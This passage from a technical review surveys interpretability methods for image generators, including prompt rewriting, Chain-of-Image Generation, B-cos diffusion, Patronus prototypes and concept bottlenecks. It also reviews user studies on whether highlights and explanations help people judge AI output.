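Suppose a user types "a lemon on a table", and the prompt rewriter produces "a rustic wooden table in morning light, with a bowl of fruit". The picture has apples and no lemon. A monitor that checks the picture against the rewritten prompt will report a match. The text-conditional noise prediction will correctly measure the influence of the rewritten prompt, but that prompt doesn't mention a lemon, so there will be no attention map for "lemon". The user may try ten more seeds, even though the rewriter dropped the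 word before denoising began.

A prompt rewriter can still be useful. Bagel generated the correct image far more often from prompts it had refined itself than from the originals. But a rewriter can also be the main cause of what the model generates, so an explanation that leaves it out may focus on the wrong step.

If the developer shows the rewritten prompt, the user can check whether it still mentions the lemon. If the user can also edit that prompt and keep the same seed, they can test whether the rewriting caused the omission. If the lemon appears once the word is restored, it was missing because of the rewriting. The user can't run this test on a closed system that rewrites every prompt, including the edited one.

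### Where the readable states lie

How hard a generator is to understand depends more on how often its computation passes through states people can interpret, and on whether anyone saves those states, than on how many components it has. The number of components is a poor guide because DiffusionGemma, for example, has the same parts whether its depth is 1.1 or 28.6 times that of Gemma 4.

This fits prompt rewriting best, because showing the line of text that passes from the rewriter to the generator removes most of the problem. It also fits long hidden computation, with one qualification. In the "Gold" example, the 3 was readable at an intermediate step, but it helps only someone who kept that step and can tell what the 3 was for.

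The claim is partly right about broken tools. In the X-ray model, much of the information about location had moved from the disease word to the end marker, so the tool was reading the wrong place. But with joint attention, the weights are still there, and researchers mainly needed a new way to separate them.

Monitors are the hardest case for the claim. The score for the lemon is easy to read before and after training, and it appears at the same point in the process. But its connection to the picture changes, and only looking at the pictures again would reveal this change.

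## Generators designed to show their steps

Developers can design a generator so that its computation passes through readable states, which may make it easier to understand. Chain-of-Image Generation, which Kim and colleagues introduced in December 2025, makes an image through a series of small edits, with readable pictures between them. Other designs change the network itself so that people can trace its output to the words of the prompt or to recognisable visual patterns.

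### One change at a time

In Chain-of-Image Generation, a language model first splits the prompt into a plan. An image model then carries out one instruction at a time:

$$I_1 = \text{generate}(P_1), \qquad I_t = \text{edit}(I_{t-1},\, P_t)$$

Here $P_t$ is the instruction for step $t$ and $I_t$ is the picture after that step. In the main experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the plans and Nano Banana drew the pictures. The first step draws the background or sketches the layout, with grey placeholders for objects. Each later step deals with one object, for example by making a car red, and the instructions forbid changes to finished parts. Every instruction also repeats the full original prompt as context.

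Kim and colleagues define readability as the requirement that each step add a single distinct visual concept, so that users can tell what a step was for just by looking at the picture. To measure it, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash check whether an object had the requested attribute before and after the step that should have added it:

| Attribute | Score before the step | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|
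| Colour | 13.12 | 88.71 |
| Shape | 59.70 | 81.13 |
| Texture | 8.65 | 74.68 |

Shape starts high because the placeholder already has the object's outline.

These scores show that the edits usually worked, but the definition requires more. The judge was told which object and attribute to look for, so the test doesn't show whether an onlooker could work out a step's purpose. It also doesn't check whether other parts of the picture changed. A stricter test would be to show people two successive pictures and ask them what was different. The December version used a model instead of human judges. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, that a human study has validated their results.

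Their definition of causal relevance requires each step to contribute something that lasts until the final picture. They changed the colour in one instruction, such as "red bowl" to "blue bowl", and scored how well the pictures matched the new colour. The score was 1.35 in unaltered runs, 85.32 straight after the altered step and 89.52 in the final picture. This is strong evidence that the instructions control colours. In *UReason*, by contrast, Bagel often wrote a correct plan and drew something else. The test covered only colours. If the researchers also changed the colour in the repeated original prompt, later steps could have taken the new colour from there, and the result would overstate how much each picture passes on to the next.

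### What the extra steps gain and cost

Kim and colleagues compared the chain with Nano Banana drawing the whole picture in one pass:

| Benchmark | One pass | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 89.91 | 94.84 |
| GenEval, counting | 92.50 | 86.25 |
| T2I-CompBench | 84.20 | 85.08 |
| ConceptMix | 86.43 | 82.86 |
| Entity Collapse | 71.7 | 77.8 |

The gain on GenEval is less impressive than it looks. The overall score is the average of six categories, and about half of the gain comes from prompts with a single object, where the score rose from 83.75 to 98.75. These scenes are too simple for the improvement to come from splitting them up. Oddly, the one-pass model scored higher with two objects (90.91) than with one.

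ConceptMix has seven levels of prompts, each combining more visual concepts than the last. The chain trailed by 0.7 points at the lowest level and by 5.6 at the highest, even though it should make complicated prompts easier. Kim and colleagues attribute this to crowded layouts, where placeholders become ambiguous and attributes leak from one object to another.

The Entity Collapse benchmark is designed to provoke a failure in which similar people merge. Each of its 300 prompts describes four people with the same job, such as four chefs, who differ in appearance and interact in pairs. The score for drawing the right number of people rose from 72.4% to 87.7%, and the score for interactions rose from 49.0% to 64.6%. The score for individual attributes barely changed.

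A six-step plan needs six runs of the image model instead of one, plus the planning, but it lets a user find the step where an error first appeared. In one example, the layout had five trucks instead of four, and adding the instruction "Delete One Truck" fixed it before the model filled in any details. The intermediate pictures don't explain why the model drew a fifth truck, though. Each edit is a full run of an opaque generator, so the whole sequence probably has about the same opaque serial depth as one-pass generation.

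Chain-of-Image Generation joins two existing models. *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels* (2026), from Meta, uses a single unified multimodal model that alternates between written thoughts and drawing actions.

### Dividing a picture among the words

Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, rebuilt the network so that its output splits into contributions from each word. An ordinary artificial neuron computes $w^Tx + b$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights and $b$ a fixed number called a bias. The bias doesn't come from any input, so nobody can credit it to a word. A B-cos neuron has no bias and computes

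$$f(x) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\;\hat{w}^{T}x$$

where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. The cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction, and a setting of $B$ above 1 shrinks the output when they don't.

With $B = 2$ and $\hat{w} = (0.8, 0.6)$, the input (4, 3) points in the same direction as the weights and gives an output of 5. The first number contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the second contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The input (0, 5) has the same length but points in a different direction. Its cosine with the weights is 0.6, which reduces the output from 3 to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

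Layers of such neurons combine into a single table of weights $W(x)$, and the output for that input is $W(x)\,x$. The relevance score of word $i$ is its share of the total:

$$S_i = \frac{\left|\sum W(x)_i\,x_i\right|}{\sum_j \left|\sum W(x)_j\,x_j\right|}$$

The sums without an index run over every pixel and colour channel.

To make this work in Stable Diffusion 2.1, Bernold and colleagues trained the network to predict the clean image instead of the noise, and to work directly on 64 × 64 pixel images. They also gave it each word's vector without context from neighbouring words, and blocked the end marker and padding. In a version with the usual text encoder, the end marker contributed more than the prompt's words, and in one example the padding supplied about 45% of the total contribution. Studies of memorized prompts and chest X-rays had found that influence shifted away from the words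 in a similar way.

The training data were 100,000 captioned pictures of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. As a check, Bernold and colleagues rebuilt a picture of "a penguin with green hat" from the word contributions alone. After they rescaled the colours, the mean squared error was 0.0045, or a typical error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The match isn't exact because the starting noise and the sampler still act as biases.

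On average, "flamingo" scored 27.8%, "cat" 15.6%, "a" 3.0% and "stock" 1.3%. When the model failed to draw a shark that was in the prompt, "shark" scored 0.18%. A score near zero indicates a missing object more clearly than a heat map does. But sharks were not among the five chosen subjects, and an error rate can't be estimated from a single example.

The scores break down one finished run. They don't predict what would happen if the user changed a word, because a new word would also change $W(x)$. With the same seed, replacing "flamingo" with "pizza" changed the picture completely, while replacing "small" with "big" changed only some colours. Bernold and colleagues admit that the link between a word's relevance and changes in the picture isn't immediately clear.

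The formula can also miss real effects. The model stores each colour value with its complement, such as 0.8 for red and 0.2 for "not red". If a word adds 0.3 to every red value and subtracts 0.3 from every complement, the two sums cancel and the word scores zero, even though it made the picture redder.

The method lowers image quality somewhat. On their poster, Bernold and colleagues attribute the loss to predicting the clean image and report that removing the text encoder slightly improved the FID. A B-cos version that predicts the noise makes better pictures, but its word contributions add up to something that looks like noise. Even after the researchers added the starting noise back, a penguin's orange beak came out bright blue.

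### Learned visual patterns

Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli (2025), in *Patronus*, made visual patterns readable instead of words. Their model, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, learns up to 100 prototypes, each a vector that stands for a pattern such as curly hair or a white collar. During training, a small encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector and finds the patch closest to each prototype. If the squared distance is $d^2$, the prototype's score is

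$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 9 gives a score of 0.11, a distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a near-perfect match gives a much higher one. The diffusion model receives the list of scores in place of a prompt.

Nobody labels the prototypes in advance. To find out what one represents, Weng and colleagues raise its score, keep the other scores fixed, regenerate the picture and look at what changed. Because the generator uses these scores, this directly tests their causal relevance.

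The same test can reveal unwanted associations. Weng and colleagues trained a model on faces in which everyone with blonde or brown hair smiled and nobody with black hair did. Raising the black-hair score removed the smile from a generated face. A user could learn from this that the model had tied smiling to hair colour, which a map of the smile's location wouldn't show.

The prototypes describe patches, so features of the whole face, such as age, are hard to find in any single prototype. The explanation is also incomplete when a new face is generated without a reference picture, because a second diffusion model first generates the list of scores. It may be true that the hair is curly because the curly-hair score was high, but the second model's steps have no such explanation for why it produced that score.

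Weng and colleagues compared Patronus's image quality with that of two other models that add an encoder, DiffAE and InfoDiff. On celebrity faces, Patronus had a better FID, 14.6 against 22.3 for the best version of the others. On three other datasets it was worse, slightly on one (32.9 against 31.5) and by more on the others (14.7 against 7.4, and 37.3 against 30.9). None of these comparisons includes the same generator without prototypes, so they can't show how much the prototypes reduce image quality.

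Prototypes provide much weaker evidence when they are outside the generator. Dey and Saikia (2026), in *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, trained an ordinary diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI images, then used three separate prototype networks to compare its output with patterns from real scans. They scored the faithfulness of each network's explanations as

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{NIS}_j(x)\cdot \text{corr}(p_j, x)$$

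where $m$ is the number of prototypes, $\text{NIS}_j$ is an influence score for prototype $p_j$, and corr is its correlation with the matching region of the picture. The best network scored 0.1534 and the others 0.1420 and 0.0965.

Both parts of this formula measure resemblance, since the influence score is itself a rescaled similarity. Dey and Saikia never changed the generator or its training data to see whether the output changed accordingly, so the score doesn't measure how faithfully the explanation describes what the model did. The score's upper limit also depends on the number of prototypes, $m$. The influence scores add up to 1 and no correlation exceeds 1, so $F$ can't exceed $1/m$. By this formula, a score of 0.1534 is possible only with six prototypes or fewer, and a network could score higher just by having fewer of them.

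### Concepts chosen in advance

A concept bottleneck makes a network pass information through a layer of concepts that people have chosen. In the original classifiers from 2020, a network might first estimate a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then identify the species from those estimates. A picture contains more than any fixed list of concepts can describe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a report by the developer Guide Labs, explains that generators with a bottleneck therefore add an unnamed channel for the rest. A training penalty pushes this channel and the concept layer to carry different information.

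*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) puts the bottleneck in the middle of the denoising network. The first half of the network produces an internal vector $h$, from which a classifier estimates the probability of each concept. A user can replace these estimates with chosen values $c'$, for example by changing "smiling" from 0.1 to 0.9. The second half then estimates the noise:

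$$\hat{e} = g\left(f(c', h),\, k\right)$$

Here $f$ combines the concepts with $h$, and $k$ holds details that skip connections carry around the bottleneck. The user's change can affect the picture, as causal relevance requires. But $h$ and $k$ also reach the second half, so the picture can depend on unnamed information. Researchers could measure this dependence by fixing the concepts and checking how much the pictures still vary.

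The early versions required training a generator from scratch on pictures with concept labels. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, add the layer to a finished generator, using no real pictures and few or no human labels. On faces and birds, they report improvements of about 25% on average over earlier work, with training 4 to 15 times faster. However, *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) notes that in image classifiers, getting concepts from pretrained models instead of labelled data makes the concept predictions less reliable, and the same may be true in generators.

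A concept bottleneck uses concepts that people name in advance, so it can't show one that nobody thought to include. With a sparse autoencoder, people have to name the features after the model has learned them.

### Whether the designs work at current scale

The designs leave different things readable, and each leaves a route by which unreadable information can affect the picture:

| Design | What people can read | What remains unreadable | Generator tested |
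|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Image Generation | The plan and the picture after each step | Everything within an edit | Nano Banana |
| B-cos diffusion | Each word's share of the picture | The effect of the starting noise | Small version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| Patronus | Scores for visual patterns | How the second model chooses the scores | Models of faces, clothes, small photographs and chest X-rays |
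| Concept bottleneck | Chosen concepts | The unnamed channel and skip connections | Mainly models of faces and birds |

If a user asks for a penguin with a green hat and gets a penguin without one, the chain would show whether the plan left out the hat or the edit failed. A B-cos model would give "hat" a low score if the word had contributed little. A concept bottleneck could show that the hat was missing only if someone had included hats among its concepts. Patronus takes no prompt, so it couldn't compare the picture with the request.

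Only Chain-of-Image Generation has been tested on a large commercial generator, which was possible because it doesn't need access to the image model's internals. The B-cos model was trained on a single graphics card in about three days. None of these experiments shows that a readable design inside the network would work in an image generator the size of FLUX.

The best evidence that such designs can scale comes from text. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company reports that the model can trace any token to the input, to named concepts and to training data, and that it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* reports that the concept layer adds a small, constant overhead to both ordinary and diffusion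 language models. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the models' internal representations matched human concepts better as training compute increased.

A forum post about *Steerling-8B* argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts didn't affect its decisions. Guide Labs also reports being able to suppress or amplify concepts during generation, which would be evidence that they do. But this would show only that a concept can change the output, as with steering a dog into a picture, not that the concept produced a particular word.

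## How people use these signals

An accurate, readable signal can still not help anyone. The clearest experiment on this comes from programming, where a person has to find the mistakes in code a language model has drafted.

### Highlighting uncertain code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a faulty draft solution from OpenAI's Codex model. For each programmer, one draft had no highlighting and the other two were each highlighted in a different way.

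A language model computes a probability for each word it generates, and the first kind of highlighting marked words with a probability below 0.694. The second kind marked words that a person was likely to edit. To find these, the researchers had six other programmers correct each draft, and highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

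| Average result | No highlights | Improbable words | Words likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers worked significantly faster with the second kind of highlighting than with the first. Its speed advantage over no highlighting was marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably made the effect on speed look smaller than it was, since 70% of programmers ran out of time with no highlighting, 70% with the first kind, and 44% with the second.

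The first kind of highlight, which marks improbable words, failed because a word can be improbable without being wrong. If a model gives five equally good variable names a probability of 0.2 each, the display will highlight whichever one it picks. A wrong word gets no highlight if the model gives it a high probability. In the study, these highlights fell on correct words such as "class" and "return" but missed the error "end", which isn't a Python keyword. In one draft, the second kind marked a single "0", and deleting it made the code pass every test.

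The programmers responded differently to the two kinds of highlighting. They left 73.9% of the highlighted improbable words unchanged, about the same as when those words had no highlight (76.8%). Highlighting the words likely to be edited cut the share left unchanged from 53.5% to 35.3%. One programmer said of the improbable words that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

A raw confidence score reflects how many ways the model could have continued, but users want to know what to fix. The score can still be useful for sorting whole answers, as Vazhentsev and colleagues found with text diffusion models. Sorting only requires that low scores go with bad answers on average, whereas highlighting a word for the user to fix requires the score to be right about that particular word.

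The second kind of highlighting had an unfair advantage because it came from people who had corrected the same drafts. It also isn't a self-monitoring signal, since the information came from outside the model. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general version on records of how programmers edit suggested code, but they didn't test one. HEaD+ combines the two approaches. It uses the generator's internal states, but it was trained on which objects were missing from finished pictures, which is what a user cares about.

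Highlights can only mark code that is present, so they can't show that something is missing. The draft with the extra "0" also had no code to handle an unusual input, and the tests didn't check for it. Some programmers in every condition submitted the draft without adding that code. Those with the second kind of highlighting did so soonest, after 6.84 minutes on average, though there were only three of them. Several participants said that they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. A heat map likewise can't mark the lemon if it is missing from a picture.

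The programmers also disliked a single percentage for the whole draft, because it didn't help them find the error. An overall score is more useful for pictures, where a user can discard a bad one and generate another without finding the fault.

### Teaching people how the model works

Several tools show people what happens inside an image generator. Diffusion Explainer is an interactive website that animates the denoising steps of Stable Diffusion and lets users change the guidance scale, the seed and a few words of the prompt. In *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), 56 people with little knowledge of AI used the website and read a popular blog post, in either order.

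Of the 56 participants, 44 preferred the website to the blog post. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the website 4.29 and the blog post 2.91 for explaining the guidance scale, and 4.16 and 2.86 for explaining how changes to a prompt affect the picture. These ratings measure satisfaction and how well people felt they understood. The study included a quiz, but only to check that participants had used each tool, with questions such as which guidance scales the website offered.

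The website also explains the model in general, using 13 prepared prompts. Users may learn what a seed does, but they can't find out why, for example, a dog they asked for is missing from their own picture.

In *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability*, Auman, Bhati and colleagues (2025) added heat maps to a similar website. Their method works backward from the picture through the network and assigns each part a share of the result. The 35 participants, mostly students, rated their understanding at 1.97 out of 5 on average before using the site and 3.83 afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a good article might have produced the same rise. Participants gave the plots and graphs the lowest usability rating, 3.77.

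The visual tool in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (July 2026) shows how the attention maps for two words change over 30 denoising steps. In a pilot study, eight people with technical backgrounds used it to compare, for example, when the maps for "apple" and "red" settled. They rated the main views 4 or higher out of 5, and most of them correctly reported that one run had four phases.

That answer shows that participants could read the display. It is little evidence of whether they understood the model, because the researchers had chosen to divide every run into four phases and the display marked those phases. The researchers included no comparison condition and didn't ask anyone to improve a picture. The paper warns that users may take the maps as proof of what caused the image.

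### Revising a prompt

*PromptCharm* (2024) comes closer to testing whether showing users each word's influence leads to better pictures. Its interface colours each word of the prompt according to DAAM, which sums the word's attention weights. Users can halve or double a word's attention with a slider and generate the picture again.

Twelve people, mostly graduate students, tried to reproduce target pictures in 15 minutes each. The researchers measured success by structural similarity, where 1 means an identical image. The average score was 0.479 with a plain text box, 0.574 with a tool that rewrites prompts automatically, and 0.648 with PromptCharm. In a second study, 12 other people made pictures from their own ideas. They gave PromptCharm a median rating of 6 out of 7 for how well the pictures matched what they wanted, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the other tools. One of them wrote a prompt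 so long that the model left out the cat, then got it back by raising the attention to "cat".

The first study measured an improvement in the images, while the second mainly measured satisfaction. Both samples are small, and only about four people tried each target picture with each tool. PromptCharm added the slider, a search for styles and a tool for redrawing part of a picture at the same time as the colours, so the colours may have contributed little, although 11 of the 12 people in the first study said they helped. A stricter test would keep the slider and give some users colours taken from an unrelated prompt. If those users did just as well, trial and error with the slider would explain the improvement.

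*PrompTHis* (2024) arranges a user's past pictures in a graph and labels the links between them with the prompt words that changed. It uses no internal signals from the model. Eleven postgraduates studied recorded sessions and answered questions that had known answers, so this study did measure understanding. They scored 96.92% on questions about which words separated two groups of pictures, but 78.12% on questions about what particular words did. Some reported a word's most obvious effect and overlooked that it had a different effect in other prompts. This study had no comparison condition either.

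In a separate interview, a designer using the graph noticed that a group of disappointing pictures began when he added "album cover" to the prompt. He stopped using the phrase and got better results. Removing a phrase and comparing the pictures is a simple causal test that anyone can run without access to the model's internals, although a change of seed can also change the pictures.

### Confidence without better judgment

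The largest of these studies tested whether people understand explanations as well as they think they do. Evirgen (2023), in *Exploring User-Centric Generative Models*, recruited 473 online workers and showed them four kinds of explanation for pictures from Stable Diffusion. For the heat maps, participants had to match two maps to two words. Every task had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

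| Explanation | Confidence (0–10) | Confidence rescaled to 50–100% | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other pictures made with the same keyword | 8.6 | 93.1% | 78.8% |
| Attention heat map for each keyword | 7.8 | 89.0% | 65.9% |
| Pictures made with some keywords left out | 4.7 | 73.3% | 65.2% |
| A number for each keyword's contribution | 5.1 | 75.5% | 59.9% |

The tasks differed in difficulty, so the accuracy figures can't be used to rank the explanations. Within each row, confidence exceeded accuracy, and the gap was widest for heat maps, at 23 percentage points. Part of this result depends on the rescaling, which treats a confidence of 0 as a 50% chance of being right. If participants meant 4.7 out of 10 as 47%, they were underconfident about the pictures with keywords left out. But they were overconfident about heat maps under either interpretation, even though Evirgen had chosen pairs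 of maps that were visibly different.

A participant who matched every map correctly would have shown only that the maps are readable. The task didn't test whether the word had caused anything in the highlighted region.

Participants did not favor the explanations that provide causal evidence. They chose the example pictures 83.7% of the time and the pictures with keywords left out only 26.0% of the time, even though leaving out a keyword is the only one of the four methods that changes the prompt and shows the effect. Eight experienced users whom Evirgen interviewed were already changing their prompts to see what happened.

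Research on other AI systems has found a more serious problem, overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as accepting incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision to AI. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied people checking facts that an AI had extracted from documents. Some saw the full source, some the relevant passage, and some an explanation by a language model. The explanations made checking fast, but people who saw them trusted the AI too much and were less likely to detect its errors.

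*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. If so, a fluent sentence about a crowded table could make a user trust an image generator more, even if the sentence is false.

One reply is that explanations help when they let people check the answer. Evirgen attributes this view to Fok and Weld, and adds that explanations of image generators are easier to verify than traditional AI explanations because a picture carries more information. Even so, looking at the picture can't confirm what caused it. A user who sees that the lemon is missing can't tell whether the crowded table was the reason. To check that, the user would have to remove the other objects on the table from the prompt and generate the picture again from the same seed.

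People can also trust a system too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. It hypothesizes that this would stop people from rejecting good advice without making them accept much more bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI* recommends making users do some of the checking, for example by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong.

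### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown ordinary users an image generator's self-monitoring signal, such as trajectory variance or the risk of a missing object, and measured whether it improved their decisions. The related paper *UncertaintyVis* (2026) tests charts that preserve uncertain wording from a source document. That wording expresses the document author's uncertainty, which is separate from the generator's uncertainty about the chart.

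Researchers could adapt the design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) to image generation. Participants in that study judged whether eight AI answers were right, earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, and rated their trust separately. In an image version, participants could see half-finished pictures with or without a warning and decide whether to stop each run. Some warnings would have to be wrong. Researchers could then count how often people stopped a good run because of a false alarm, or let a bad one continue because no warning appeared.

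### Three audiences

The best evidence supports giving prompt writers controls and records that help them try a change and compare the results, as in PromptCharm and PrompTHis. Experienced users told Evirgen that they wanted to fix their prompts, not the model. A warning can also help without anyone reading it. HEaD+, for example, produced more complete pictures by using warnings to restart runs automatically. Telling users which words trigger a copied image looks just as practical, but Wen and colleagues edited the prompts themselves, so nobody knows how well ordinary users would do with this feedback.

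A developer looking for a fault can use signals that would mean nothing to most users, if they can change a signal's value and run the model again. For example, raising the black-hair score in Patronus exposed an unwanted link between hair colour and smiling. This is evidence that the method can reveal a fault, but the researchers had put that link into the training data and knew what to look for. A user study would measure how quickly developers find planted faults they haven't been told about, with and without the tool.

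The programming study suggests that expertise would matter. Across all conditions, people with less than a year of Python passed 8.3% of the tests, compared with 51.5% for those with more than five years. The less experienced programmers struggled to work out what to do about a highlight.

Restarting until a generated brain scan looks normal, as an illustrator might do with a picture, wouldn't make the scan more accurate, because it has to match a particular patient. A professional who relies on a generated medical image needs a warning with known error rates, ideally one that marks the doubtful region. The most relevant evidence is for local intrinsic dimension. Using it to correct simulated low-dose scans made bleeding somewhat easier for a program to detect, but this doesn't show that radiologists would make better diagnoses if they could see the signal.

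Attention maps are a riskier choice for this audience. In the chest X-ray model with the more realistic images, the maps for disease names located the disease little better than chance. Written reasons are also risky. *Beyond Explainable AI* cites a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent rationales led people to defer to its recommendations even when those were wrong.
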